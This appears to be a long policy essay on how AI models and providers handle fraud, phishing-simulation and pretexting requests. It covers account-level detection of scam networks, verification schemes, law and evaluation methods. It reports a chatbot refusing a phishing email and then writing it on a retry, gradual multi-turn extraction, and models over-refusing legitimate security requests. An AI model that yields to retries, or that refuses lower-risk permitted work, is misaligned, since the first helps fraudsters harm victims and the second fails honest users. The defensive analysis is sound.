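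The user's honesty doesn't help here, and asking about his purpose wouldn't either. If he mentions that the instruction came by email, the model should suggest he call his boss on her usual number before passing it on. If her phone is off because of the flight, he can try someone else who would know about the invoice. This advice takes one sentence and doesn't imply anything bad about him.

### Why checks work when the text is perfect

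A clerk can't rely on awkward wording to spot a fraudulent payment email, because a capable model can remove it. However well the email is written, the clerk can check it by calling the chief executive on a number the company had before the email arrived and asking whether she sent it.

A fraudster using a cloned voice can call the clerk and sound exactly like the chief executive, but usually can't answer when the clerk calls the chief executive's own phone.

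In August 2025, home buyers wired over $449,000 after receiving an email from someone posing as their lawyers. The real lawyers were easy to reach and later tried to help recover the money, so a call to their office before the transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The FBI's recovery team found the full sum still in the receiving account, but the 20% return rate for British CEO scams suggests that most victims can't expect the same.

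A bank's inquiry stopped a larger theft in Oregon, where a city government office wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire. But the receiving bank asked only because a complaint in the Missouri case had led to a freeze on the same account a month earlier. Cases like these show how confirming payment instructions can stop a fraud, but they don't measure how many frauds call-backs prevent.

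Dual approval means that two people must agree to a payment. Suppose each of them would miss a particular fraud one time in five. If they judge independently, both will miss it one time in 25, but if the second person approves whatever the first has approved, the fraud still succeeds one time in five. The second approver therefore needs to check the bank details or make a call, not just reread the email.

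These checks mean a model can write a clear and persuasive payment email, because a company with good procedures doesn't rely on fraudsters writing badly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a sentence that talks the clerk out of checking. Such a sentence could help a fraudster more than any improvement in style, because it removes the protection that would have worked against even a perfect email.

Telling someone to skip a check can do damage even when the sender is honest. A clerk who regularly gets genuine orders from the chief executive to skip approval will find nothing odd about a forged one. Parents are similarly vulnerable if their children often ask for money and tell them not to call. A model that declines to write these instructions helps keep them unusual, so recipients can still treat them as a warning.

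### Polishing an existing draft

Some users paste in a draft and ask the model to improve it. Polishing a three-sentence message is almost the same as writing it, so the model should treat the draft as it would a request to write that message. It can correct the spelling in a student's message to family or make an executive's payment email less abrupt. It shouldn't strengthen an instruction to skip approval just because the user wrote the first version.

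People often ask a model to make a message more convincing, and the request is usually less suspicious than it sounds. An honest sender can be more convincing by including facts the recipient can check, such as a landlord's name or a purchase order number, and the model can ask for these. Adding pressure would also make the message more effective, but it would help a fraudster at least as much as an honest sender.

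If a user asks the model to take out the line about confirming the bank details, the model can do that, but it shouldn't replace the line with an assurance that somebody has already checked them. That assurance may be false, and a clerk who believes it won't call the supplier to check. If the user says that a colleague has confirmed the details, the model can include the colleague's name and the date in the email and still ask the clerk to call the supplier.

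The user may not have written the pasted text. A mother might paste in a message from an unknown number, supposedly her child's new one, and ask only, "Can you make this clearer?" If the model assumes she wrote it, it might polish a message someone is using to rob her. When the conversation doesn't show who wrote the message, the model can say that it closely resembles a common scam and that, if she received it, she should call her child's old number before replying.

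## Answering requests for pretexting dialogues and practice phishing emails

The messages in requests A and B are true when an honest person sends them, but the caller in request C is lying no matter who asks for the dialogue. The model therefore can't make the dialogue safe by keeping it truthful. It has to judge whether someone will use the dialogue to deceive a real person and, if so, whether a person with the authority to approve that has approved it.

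Film scenes and practice calls in which the call-centre worker knows the caller is a colleague deceive nobody. A phishing simulation does deceive staff, because it only works if they believe the fake message is real, but it is legitimate because their employer ordered it.

### How employers authorise a deception

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. In 2023 the centre sent its employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. Employees knew that such tests took place, but not when, and had been assured that the results wouldn't affect their jobs.

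The emails came from the security company Proofpoint's template library, and IT staff set the mail system to let them through. Anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page or, in the comparison group, an error page. The data included clicks and time on the training page, but no passwords.

An authorised trainer therefore doesn't need some things that a fraudster does, such as wording that gets past a mail filter. When UC San Diego Health got the settings wrong for one group of employees in each of two months, the mail system quarantined nearly all of the test emails sent to them. A trainer can ask IT to fix the settings, but a fraudster would have to reword the email. A user who wants a practice email to get past a filter may still be honest, since some companies test their filters, but the request fits fraud better than training.

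Companies also hire security testers to phone their staff. The company and the tester normally agree in writing beforehand who the tester may call, when, and under what false identity, and what will happen to anything an employee gives away. The company usually names a contact who can confirm that the test is genuine if an employee reports the call. This agreement protects the tester as well as the staff, because without it the call would look like attempted fraud.

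The client's permission covers only the client's own staff and accounts, so a tester who phoned a supplier's employees would need the supplier's agreement too.

### Six versions of request C

How a model should respond depends on what the dialogue is for and how much information the model has about the person asking. This table compares an anonymous user with a customer of a security-training product whose operator checks companies before accepting them.

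| What the user wants | Anonymous user | Customer of the training product |
|---|---|---|
| A film scene in which a fake IT caller gets a login code | Write it | Write it |
| A training dialogue with the warning signs marked | Write it, and have the employee end the call | Write it with whatever ending the lesson needs |
| A practice call in which the model plays the caller | Play the caller, with pauses for feedback | Play the caller, with or without pauses |
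| A caller's script with a reply to every objection | Explain the caller's tactics and script the employee's side | Write it |
| The same script for a real firm and a named employee | Refuse, and offer the training dialogue | Write it only if the firm is the customer and has authorised the test |
| Lines to use on an employee who is on the phone now | Refuse | Refuse |

In a film scene, the audience has to understand the trick and worry about the employee, but the trick doesn't have to work on a real help desk. The screenwriter loses little if the company is invented and the login procedure stays vague. If the user asks for three different replies to each thing the employee might say, the request is closer to one for a caller's script, even if the user calls it a scene.

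In a good training dialogue, a caller claiming to be from the help desk mentions a problem with the employee's account, hurries her and asks for a code. The employee says she will call back on the number in the staff directory, and the caller tries to keep her on the line. Notes beside the text mark the unexpected call, the hurry, the request for a code and the resistance to a call-back. The employee's response shows staff what to do, and a fraudster who copies the dialogue gets a script for a call that fails. A trainer may also want a version in which the employee gives in, so that staff can compare the two, and the model can write one for the training product's customers.

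Practice calls suit call-centre workers, who often deal with attackers posing as customers locked out of their accounts. The worker practises refusing politely while the caller pleads. A model can play a different caller each time, which a printed dialogue can't do.

When the model plays the caller in a practice call, a fraudster could type in what a real employee says and read the model's replies aloud. Pausing every few lines to tell the trainee what went well is good teaching, and it would also make the replies awkward to use on a real call. If the user plays the caller and asks how to be more convincing, the model should treat the request like one for the caller's script.

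For the last row, the user might write that the employee has just asked for a staff number and that they need a quick answer. An authorised tester could have prepared for that question before the call, and the model has no time to learn anything about the person on the line.

### What a system prompt has to establish

The right-hand column depends on the operator's checks on users, not on the product's subject. For example, a free public website may have a system prompt that describes the model as a security-training assistant. This description indicates what users will ask about, but anyone can use the site, so the model should answer as it would an anonymous user.

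A more useful system prompt would state that every customer is a company whose identity the operator has confirmed, and that the user works in its security or training team. In the earlier illustrative figures, such checks cut the share of fraudsters from 3% to 0.1%, enough to make the long script worth writing. The operator could also supply the customer's name with each request, so that the model could write for that firm and refuse a script aimed at any other.

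Honest trainers who are anonymous get less help under this policy. They still get a dialogue, a practice partner and an explanation of the caller's tactics, which cover most of what a lesson needs. Independent testers lose the most because they need the caller's side of the script.

### Details that turn a lesson into a tool

When an anonymous user asks for a full script aimed at a named employee, the model should decline to write it, even with the name left blank. The request for a real name is evidence that the user plans to make the call, because a lesson works equally well with an invented employee. Removing the name would achieve nothing, since a fraudster could fill it in within seconds.

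A caller's replies to an employee's objections are especially useful to a fraudster, but they are also what staff most need to practise against. The model can often help by writing the employee's lines instead of the caller's. For each kind of pressure, such as a threat that the account will close, it can give the employee a firm and polite answer. Staff learn how to resist the pressure, and the script describes the caller's tactics only in the general terms that public warnings already use.

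Any realistic version of request C includes the caller asking for the code, but it doesn't have to include what the caller does next. A lesson can stop as the employee starts to read out the digits, and a tester can record that the employee was willing without using the code. A user who wants to know how to use the code before it expires is asking for help with the theft itself.

A practice email usually needs a link, but the model can leave a placeholder for it. The software that sends the simulation can then add a link that records the click and opens a training page. A copy of the company's login page that stores what people type is much more dangerous, because it would collect real passwords even in an honest test. Some simulations measure whether people type anything, but a page can record that without storing the text.

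### Practice emails and data for detectors

Suppose the office manager of a 30-person firm asks for a practice phishing email. The model can write one about a shared document, with an invented sender and a placeholder for the link, and add a short explanation of the warning signs to show anyone who clicks. In the German university's trial, a model's untailored email did no better than a human-written template, so a fraudster would gain little from this email.

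The answer changes if the manager wants 30 emails that each mention the recipient's current project. Tailoring raised click rates in that trial, and an anonymous user could send the same emails as an attack. The model can instead offer one email for each department, which still lets the firm test whether its accounts team falls for fake invoices.

A company that trains fraud detectors, as in OpenAI's example from 2024, wants thousands of varied phishing emails but doesn't plan to send any of them. It can therefore accept emails with only invented recipients and companies, which a fraudster would have to replace. That is only a partial safeguard because a simple program could make the replacements.

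If every phishing example contains the same placeholder web address, the detector may learn to recognise that address and little else, so the company has to vary the addresses before training. Thousands of varied emails would save a fraudster a lot of work, even without real addresses. Requests on that scale should therefore come through an operator that the provider has checked.

### Does phishing training work?

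The case for helping trainers is stronger if their training protects people. The study at UC San Diego Health is among the best tests of this, because it randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of roughly equal size. Employees in four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked the link in a test email. The page was either static or interactive, and its advice was either general or specific to that email. The fifth group saw only an error page.

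Training helped only slightly. Ho and colleagues found that the trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. For an email that imitated the document-signing service Docusign, about 11% of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 10% of trained ones. An attacker may need only one click, and at those rates a company of 1,000 people would still produce roughly 100 with training, compared with 110 without it.

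The pretext affected click rates much more than the training did. An email about resetting an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the holiday policy got 30.8%.

The effect was small partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and only 24% ended with the employee completing the training. In the interactive groups, people who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who hadn't. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway. People who completed more static sessions were more likely to click.

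The medical centre also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month did no better than those who had last taken it more than a year before.

Earlier studies disagree about how much training helps, partly because they took place in different settings. Volunteers in laboratory studies often improved, but they had agreed to spend time on the material. Ho and colleagues also review a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. In a later, smaller trial by the same group, training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests.

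These results justify only a modest estimate of the benefit of a practice email, especially for a large employer that can already buy templates. A small firm without a supplier gains more from a model's help. A single generic email also adds little to the harm a fraudster can do, so helping is still reasonable.

The benefit is less certain for request C, because the study counted clicks on links at one organisation and didn't test telephone calls. The result for interactive sessions is a weak reason to prefer a practice call to a printed dialogue, since the setting and the task are different.

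### Simulations as a measurement

Phishing simulations can be worth running even if nobody learns from them, because they show how exposed an organisation is. In the study by Ho and colleagues, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month. By the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Such results give a security team good reason to spend money on technical defences instead of relying on staff to spot every fake. Ho and colleagues suggest hardware security keys and password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct site.

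However, simulation results are easy to misread. If a company sent the Outlook email in January and the holiday email in June, its click rate would rise seventeenfold even if its staff hadn't changed. Sending them in the opposite order would make almost any training look very effective. A fair comparison needs emails of similar difficulty, or an untrained group that gets the same emails.

If a model quietly made a practice phishing email less convincing, fewer employees would click on it, and the company would conclude that its staff were safer than they are.

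Clicks also don't show how quickly employees report suspicious emails, which an organisation needs to know because one report within minutes may protect everybody else. Ho and colleagues didn't study whether training made people report faster. Other researchers have found that simulations can cause stress and make people tired of security warnings, although employees who agreed to interviews often thought well of the simulations.

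### Verified access for security professionals

If a provider has verified a user's identity, the model's response depends less on guesswork. Irregular lists verification as one of several options between allowing a request and refusing it, and recommends it for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity. Complexity is a poor guide for social engineering, since phoning somebody and claiming to work in IT takes little technical knowledge. A real target or a large number of messages would be a better reason to require verification.

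By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had schemes for verified security professionals, but neither clearly covers request C.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Defense Access is for work such as investigating attacks and analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply with a government photo ID. Red Team Access is open only to organisations and covers authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids.

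Applicants for Red Team Access must supply evidence of their work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for instance, needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent test report, client reference or statement of work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which is similar to the written permission a telephone tester needs.

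However, the verification programme changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 don't cover fraud or "social engineering without malware or other cyber context", though separate classifiers block some excluded activities. It classes security awareness training as benign and phishing that delivers malware as prohibited. Fable 5 isn't in the verification programme, but if the classifiers for the programme's models have the same scope, approval would make little difference to a request for a pretexting dialogue.

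The written rules leave a similar gap. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect in November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, bans breaking into computer systems, including by social engineering, but makes an exception for authorised security testing. A separate section on fraud forbids generating content for phishing or social engineering and has no such exception. A trainer can reasonably argue that a simulation ordered by the employer isn't fraud, though the policy doesn't say so. Fiction has more explicit protection, because the policy exempts it from the ban on impersonation if the user clearly discloses that it is fiction.

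The Blue level of OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, and the Red level adds penetration testing and specialised models for approved organisations. OpenAI describes the permitted targets as "systems, applications, accounts, networks, or data" that the user owns or has permission to test. Penetration testing can include phone calls to staff, but OpenAI does not list phishing or social engineering among the uses. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide that approved users can still get refusals, for example when a request seems too ambiguous to complete safely.

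Neither scheme would currently help the training product in the table if its customers write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept such products, and OpenAI bars customer-facing uses of Daybreak. A testing firm has a better chance with Anthropic, which can approve a service where only the firm's staff use the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

Extending these schemes to social engineering would probably deter some fraudsters, because they would have to submit a passport or company registration before asking for a script. It wouldn't prove that the firm being called had agreed to the call. For that, the provider would also need the firm's authorisation, stating the dates and staff it covers, from a contact whose details the provider had found independently.

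## What the provider can do beyond the single conversation

Most chatbot users never go through an identity check, so the provider knows them mainly by what their accounts do. Someone who asks once for a message that could serve as a social engineering script could easily be a student, but an account that asks for it 40 times in a week, in separate conversations with a different name in each greeting, almost certainly doesn't belong to one. The provider has records of all 40 requests, while a model with no record of the earlier conversations gets what looks like an ordinary request each time.

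### What an account's history shows

Repetition is the easiest pattern to find, but it proves little unless the provider also considers what the messages are about. A supplier's invoicing software normally sends thousands of customers the same reminder, changing only the name and the amount, but hardly any business needs to send parents messages saying that their child has a new phone number.

Translation requests are more informative when an account translates both sides of a conversation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, where scammers often pasted in messages that seemed to come from their targets and asked the model to reply as an invented investment expert. Another network, which OpenAI named False Witness, posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its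 targets. Refusing such translations would also turn away families writing to relatives abroad. Over several weeks, though, an account like this accumulates replies from many strangers who are all discussing fees with the same lawyer.

Other requests are suspicious only in combination. False Witness asked for confidentiality agreements, which real law firms use every day. It also asked for fake bar association cards, and it used the agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

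Some of the most revealing requests aren't for messages to targets. The scam centre in Myanmar had ChatGPT allocate desks and dormitory places. Scammers in a Cambodian romance operation aimed at Indonesian men, which OpenAI named Date Bait, generated daily reports estimating how much they could take from each target in a final demand. A user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A model can refuse such a request, but only the provider can connect it to the messages the network has already sent.

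Large operations spread their work across many accounts, which makes each one look more ordinary. A provider can link accounts that share a payment card, a device, an internet address or the same unusual text. These links can mislead, since students in a hall of residence may share an internet address just as workers in a scam compound do.

### From a flag to a ban

Providers usually start with an automated classifier that scores activity for signs of fraud. Investigators then examine the accounts it flags. The provider bans the accounts they confirm as fraudulent and shares useful details with other companies or the police.

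Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a scammer. The classifier flags 90% of scammers' accounts and 1% of honest ones. Investigators then confirm 95% of the flagged scammers, but also wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged honest users.

| | Scammers' accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,990 |
| Banned after review | 855 | 100 |

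If the provider banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban eleven honest users for each scammer. Human review prevents nearly all of those mistakes, but about one ban in ten is still a mistake. Investigators also have to read the conversations of almost 10,000 honest users. At ten minutes an account, the review takes about 1,800 hours.

People who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it's a scam are especially easy to misclassify. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. If a classifier flagged conversations based only on the pasted text, up to three quarters of its flags could therefore fall on potential victims. Giving it the whole exchange would prevent many of these errors but expose more private material to automatic scanning.

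Scanning affects every user, though nobody needs to look at most of the results. Human review affects far fewer people but intrudes on them much more, and some of them aren't users. The False Witness accounts contained messages from people the scammers were trying to rob, who probably didn't know their words were going to OpenAI. An investigator has to read some of those messages to establish what the scam was.

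A casual user who is banned by mistake loses some saved conversations, but a mistaken ban on a small company that has built its product on the model can cut off all its customers at once. On appeal, someone who didn't make the original decision can correct the mistake, but the provider can't fully explain the ban without telling real scammers which pattern it detected.

If a chatbot company wrongly reports someone to a messaging company, that person may lose both accounts, and the messaging company may have no way to recheck the evidence. A phone number or web address from the scam is often enough for the messaging company to start its own investigation, and sharing it exposes much less than sharing a transcript.

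### The Poipet network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes one such investigation. It covers a network of ChatGPT accounts that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that journalists have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

The network ran fake dating profiles, and its scammers also posed as investment experts, police officers and staff of gambling sites with bonuses to pay out. It often combined these frauds, for example by using a dating persona to win a target's trust before introducing an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, produce promotional material, and make images of fake trading and gambling platforms.

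The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, and shared further evidence with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned, how long they had been active, or whether its own classifiers had flagged any of them before the lead arrived. The case is therefore better evidence that sharing information between companies helps than that a provider can find a scam alone.

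OpenAI doesn't know how much money the network took. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Multiplying the two figures would not give a usable total, because many targets may have paid nothing.

OpenAI judged that the Date Bait scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. But workers may exaggerate when they report to a supervisor, and an AI company can't look at the receiving bank accounts to check. A bank might know the sums without knowing that a model had written the scam messages.

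The Poipet accounts also contained records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't determine any individual's circumstances, but some of the people typing the requests may have been trafficked and forced to work. Banning their accounts protects the people they were deceiving but doesn't help the workers, which is a good reason to involve the authorities as well.

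### Is it better to stop scams here?

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves scams mainly to systems outside the model, and the threat reports give that choice some support. The False Witness network mostly wanted translation. Refusing such requests in the conversation would have meant refusing a huge number of honest people, whereas banning the network did not affect them. High volume and weeks of live replies help a fraudster far more than a single generic message does, and they also leave a record in the account.

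A ban comes after at least some of the harm. If Date Bait really was defrauding hundreds of people a month, each month of delay cost hundreds more people their money. According to OpenAI, scam centres also very often try to restart after a disruption, with slightly different behaviour. After WhatsApp banned one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers told targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

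How much repeated bans achieve depends on how quickly they come and how long the scammers need to recover:

share of working time lost = recovery time ÷ (time before the ban + recovery time)

Suppose a fraud network works for 30 days before each ban and needs three days to set up new accounts. It then spends about 9% of its time setting up accounts. If the provider bans it after only three days, that share rises to half. These numbers are illustrative, and a network with spare accounts would lose less time. But the example suggests that the time from a network's first fraudulent message to its ban matters more than the number of accounts banned.

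Neither bans nor refusals can reach a fraudster who runs an open-weight model. In one case OpenAI described, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A state with hundreds of staff has more alternatives than most fraudsters, so the case is weak evidence of how a small-time scammer would react to a refusal. Investigators can learn from an account that stays open, as this case shows, but in a fraud each day they wait may produce another victim.

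Account-level detection is weakest against someone who needs only one answer. A person who opens a new account, gets the email in request B and never returns leaves no pattern to detect. If a caller wants lines to use on an employee who is already on the phone, a ban next week comes too late to protect the employee. The model's judgement matters most in these cases, particularly when the user has said they are committing fraud or the answer would be unusually useful to a fraudster.

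The provider can also act before it is sure enough to ban anyone. It could limit how many versions of a message a new account can generate, or block bulk requests from a flagged account until an investigator has reviewed it. A student would never notice such limits, and although a charity writing to 5,000 donors would, a day's delay would harm it much less than a mistaken ban.

### When the model sends the message itself

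A model that only drafts a text doesn't know where the user will send it, but an agent that sends the text needs an address and may have access to much more. For request A, an agent on a student's phone could find that the student has saved the recipient as "Mum" and has texted her for years. A list of numbers with no names or earlier messages would be far stronger evidence of fraud than anything in the wording. For request B, an agent inside a company's email and accounts systems could check whether the instruction came from the chief executive's real address and whether the bank details match the supplier's last invoice.

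The agent also directly causes any harm, like the locksmith who breaks into the house in Anthropic's comparison, so it shouldn't make the call in request C unless the employer has authorised a test. But unlike a model that only writes the script, the agent can hang up when the employee hesitates.

A model's conversation with the target doesn't always reveal the fraud, though. Date Bait's social media adverts led to a chatbot running on OpenAI's models. The scammers had told it to play a flirtatious receptionist at a dating service. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. The demands for money came later, after other personas had built up his trust. OpenAI could connect the stages because the network used both ChatGPT accounts and one API customer (a developer who connects software directly to the models).

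Speed is another difference. An agent that sends a message every ten seconds sends 8,640 in a day, so the controls have to work before anything goes out, not in a review the next day. They could include a cap on the number of first-time recipients, or a pause for the user's approval before any message that asks for payment to a new account. The cap is more important for fraud, because the user's approval protects against the agent's mistakes but not against a dishonest user.

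An agent that pays bills can also receive request B, and it should then make the same checks a human clerk would.

### What the law requires of providers

Since 2024, a US rule has banned people from impersonating government bodies and businesses. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reported that the FTC had won over $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect.

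When the FTC issued the rule, it also proposed two extensions. One would ban the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a fraudster posing as somebody's child, as in request A. The other would make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for illegal impersonation. Legal Dive pointed out that this could apply to companies whose AI or payment tools scammers used. Technology groups objected that it would force companies to police misuse and would discourage useful products. That December, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with the proposal on suppliers "at this time". It continued to pursue the proposal on individuals and scheduled a hearing for January 2025.

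Suppliers can still be liable under the FTC's general power to act against deceptive practices, but the agency now interprets that power narrowly. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and banned the company from offering a review-writing service. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the agency had vacated the order.

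In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency recognised at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

A general-purpose model has too many honest uses to count as inherently deceptive, so for most AI providers, liability depends on what they know. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC concluded that this didn't establish that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the decision as largely rejecting liability for makers of neutral tools.

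On that reasoning, a high volume of messages might justify an investigation without making the provider liable. But once an investigator confirms a scam, the provider knows about it, and leaving the account open becomes much harder to defend. This gives a company some incentive not to investigate. The "reason to know" standard is meant to reduce that incentive, but the Rytr decision suggests that the signs of a scam would have to be strong for it to apply.

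In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address the role of platforms that help scammers find victims. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about search engines, social media and marketplaces that profit from optimising adverts for third parties, legitimate or not. It's unclear whether a new rule would apply to a company that only supplies a model.

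Comments closed on 30 November, and the FTC would still have to propose and adopt a rule. One opponent, the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that federal law already protects websites from liability when they recommend other people's content. The FTC says this protection covers only passive hosting. If the FTC prevails, the rule could affect scams like Date Bait, since OpenAI thinks targeted adverts were a key reason people responded to it.

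## Testing whether a policy works

To find out whether its policy works, a provider has to write test requests, decide in advance how the model should answer each one, and count how often the model helps with fraud and how often it refuses honest users. It can't rely on complaints, because fraudsters don't report that a model helped them, their victims rarely learn that a model was involved, and honest users who get a refusal often write the message themselves.

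### Pairs that differ in one detail

If the harmful requests in a test all sound sinister and the harmless ones don't, a model can pass by reacting to tone. Matched pairs prevent this because the two requests in each pair share nearly all their wording, and one detail changes the right answer, as in Tuzhykov's pairs of messages. The table gives pairs for requests A, B and C.

| Shared request | Detail that allows full help | Detail that rules it out |
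|---|---|---|
| A: a text about a new number and £800 for rent | It is for the user's mother | It is for 200 numbers |
| B: an email telling accounts to pay an invoice today | The chief executive asked her assistant to draft it | The chief executive doesn't know about it |
| C: a dialogue in which a fake IT caller asks for a code | The firm and the employee are invented | The firm and the employee are real |
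| C: a caller's script with a reply to every objection | The operator has confirmed that the user works in a company's security team | Anyone can use the operator's website |

The model should get a point only if it handles both requests in a pair correctly. A model that refuses every request, or one that helps with every request, would handle half of the individual requests correctly but wouldn't pass any pair.

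The test also needs pairs in which the changed detail should make no difference. A student might leave the parent's name blank or write the request in clumsy English. If the model helps with one version and not the other, it is reacting to an irrelevant detail.

Some requests have no single right answer, such as a request for a text asking a parent not to phone. Several people should label these independently, and the tester should record how they split. If five people split three to two, marking the model wrong for matching the minority mostly measures luck. Even experts with detailed guidelines disagree, as they did when Saebo and colleagues had them score hacking requests.

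The judges shouldn't all be fraud investigators, who mostly see dishonest messages. Someone who chases late payments for a small supplier, or works with people leaving violent partners, will recognise honest reasons that an investigator might miss.

### Context, conversation and repetition

How safely a model responds can depend on its system prompt, so testing with only one prompt can lead to choosing the wrong model for another. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic measured how often Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the rate was 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the older Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chatbot, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%.

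A tester should therefore try request C with at least an empty system prompt, one for a public website and one for a training product that checks its customers. A useful addition is a system prompt that a fraudster might write, describing a training company that doesn't exist.

The test also needs conversations of several turns, not only single messages. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave unsafe answers at a higher rate with each turn when a harmful purpose emerged gradually. A test conversation for request A could begin with the ordinary text about rent and end with the user asking what to say when the parent replies, "Which one of you is this?" The test should also include conversations in which the model refuses an honest user at first. A student might respond to the refusal by explaining about the cracked phone, and the tester should check whether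 the model then changes its answer.

Each conversation needs several runs, because models choose their words partly at random. In 2025, a reporter working on Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* asked Grok for an email to trick pensioners out of their savings. Grok refused, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter made the same request in a new session.

This randomness favours fraudsters, who need only one success. If a model helps with a fraudulent request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a suitable measure, in which the model passes for a budget of *n* attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An average over single attempts is a better measure for honest users, since many of them won't try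 again.

Wang and colleagues run every prompt 40 times and look for prompts that a model passes about half the time. Prompts that it always passes or always fails can't show whether a small policy change made a difference, whereas a pass rate near 50% can move up or down. Even with 40 runs, the margin of error for a single prompt is about 15 percentage points either way. Because the search selects borderline cases, the pass rate doesn't estimate how the model treats ordinary users.

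### Separate scores

Testers should report harmful help, over-refusal and answer quality separately, because a change can improve one and worsen another. On one set of hacking-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Saebo and colleagues show how a combined score can mislead. They add the share of safe requests a model helps with to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtract 1, so a perfect model scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.724. A blanket rule that allowed every request to analyse code and refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw would have scored 0.733, even though requests for demonstrations vary widely in risk. Astra refused every request for a demonstration, including 157 that the experts rated as lower-risk.

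Quality needs its own score because an answer that the model has weakened without saying so, such as request B's email without its deadline, passes both of the other tests. Human raters can catch such answers by comparing the draft with the request and judging whether the executive could send it unchanged.

### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its policy stops 90% of the fraud but wrongly refuses 2% of honest requests.

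| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused | 90 | 1,998 |
| Answered | 10 | 97,902 |

The model refuses 2,088 requests, and 96% of them are honest. A test with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests would not show this. With 1,000 of each, the same policy would refuse 900 fraudulent requests and 20 honest ones, so only about 2% of its refusals would be mistakes.

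Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model that helped everybody would stop no fraud and still handle 99.9% of the requests correctly, compared with 98% for this policy.

To decide whether the policy is worth having, the provider has to weigh the stakes. In the illustrative figures for request A, an answer is worth $5 to an honest user and adds $95 of harm when it goes to a fraudster. Stopping 90 fraudsters prevents $8,550 of harm, but refusing 1,998 honest users costs them $9,990, so the policy does slightly more harm than good. If the provider cut wrongful refusals from 2% to 1%, honest users would lose only $4,995 and the policy would be clearly worthwhile. Raising the share of fraud stopped from 90% to 99% would prevent only another $855 of harm.

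### How many trials are enough

A model that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have an error rate of nearly 1%. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error.

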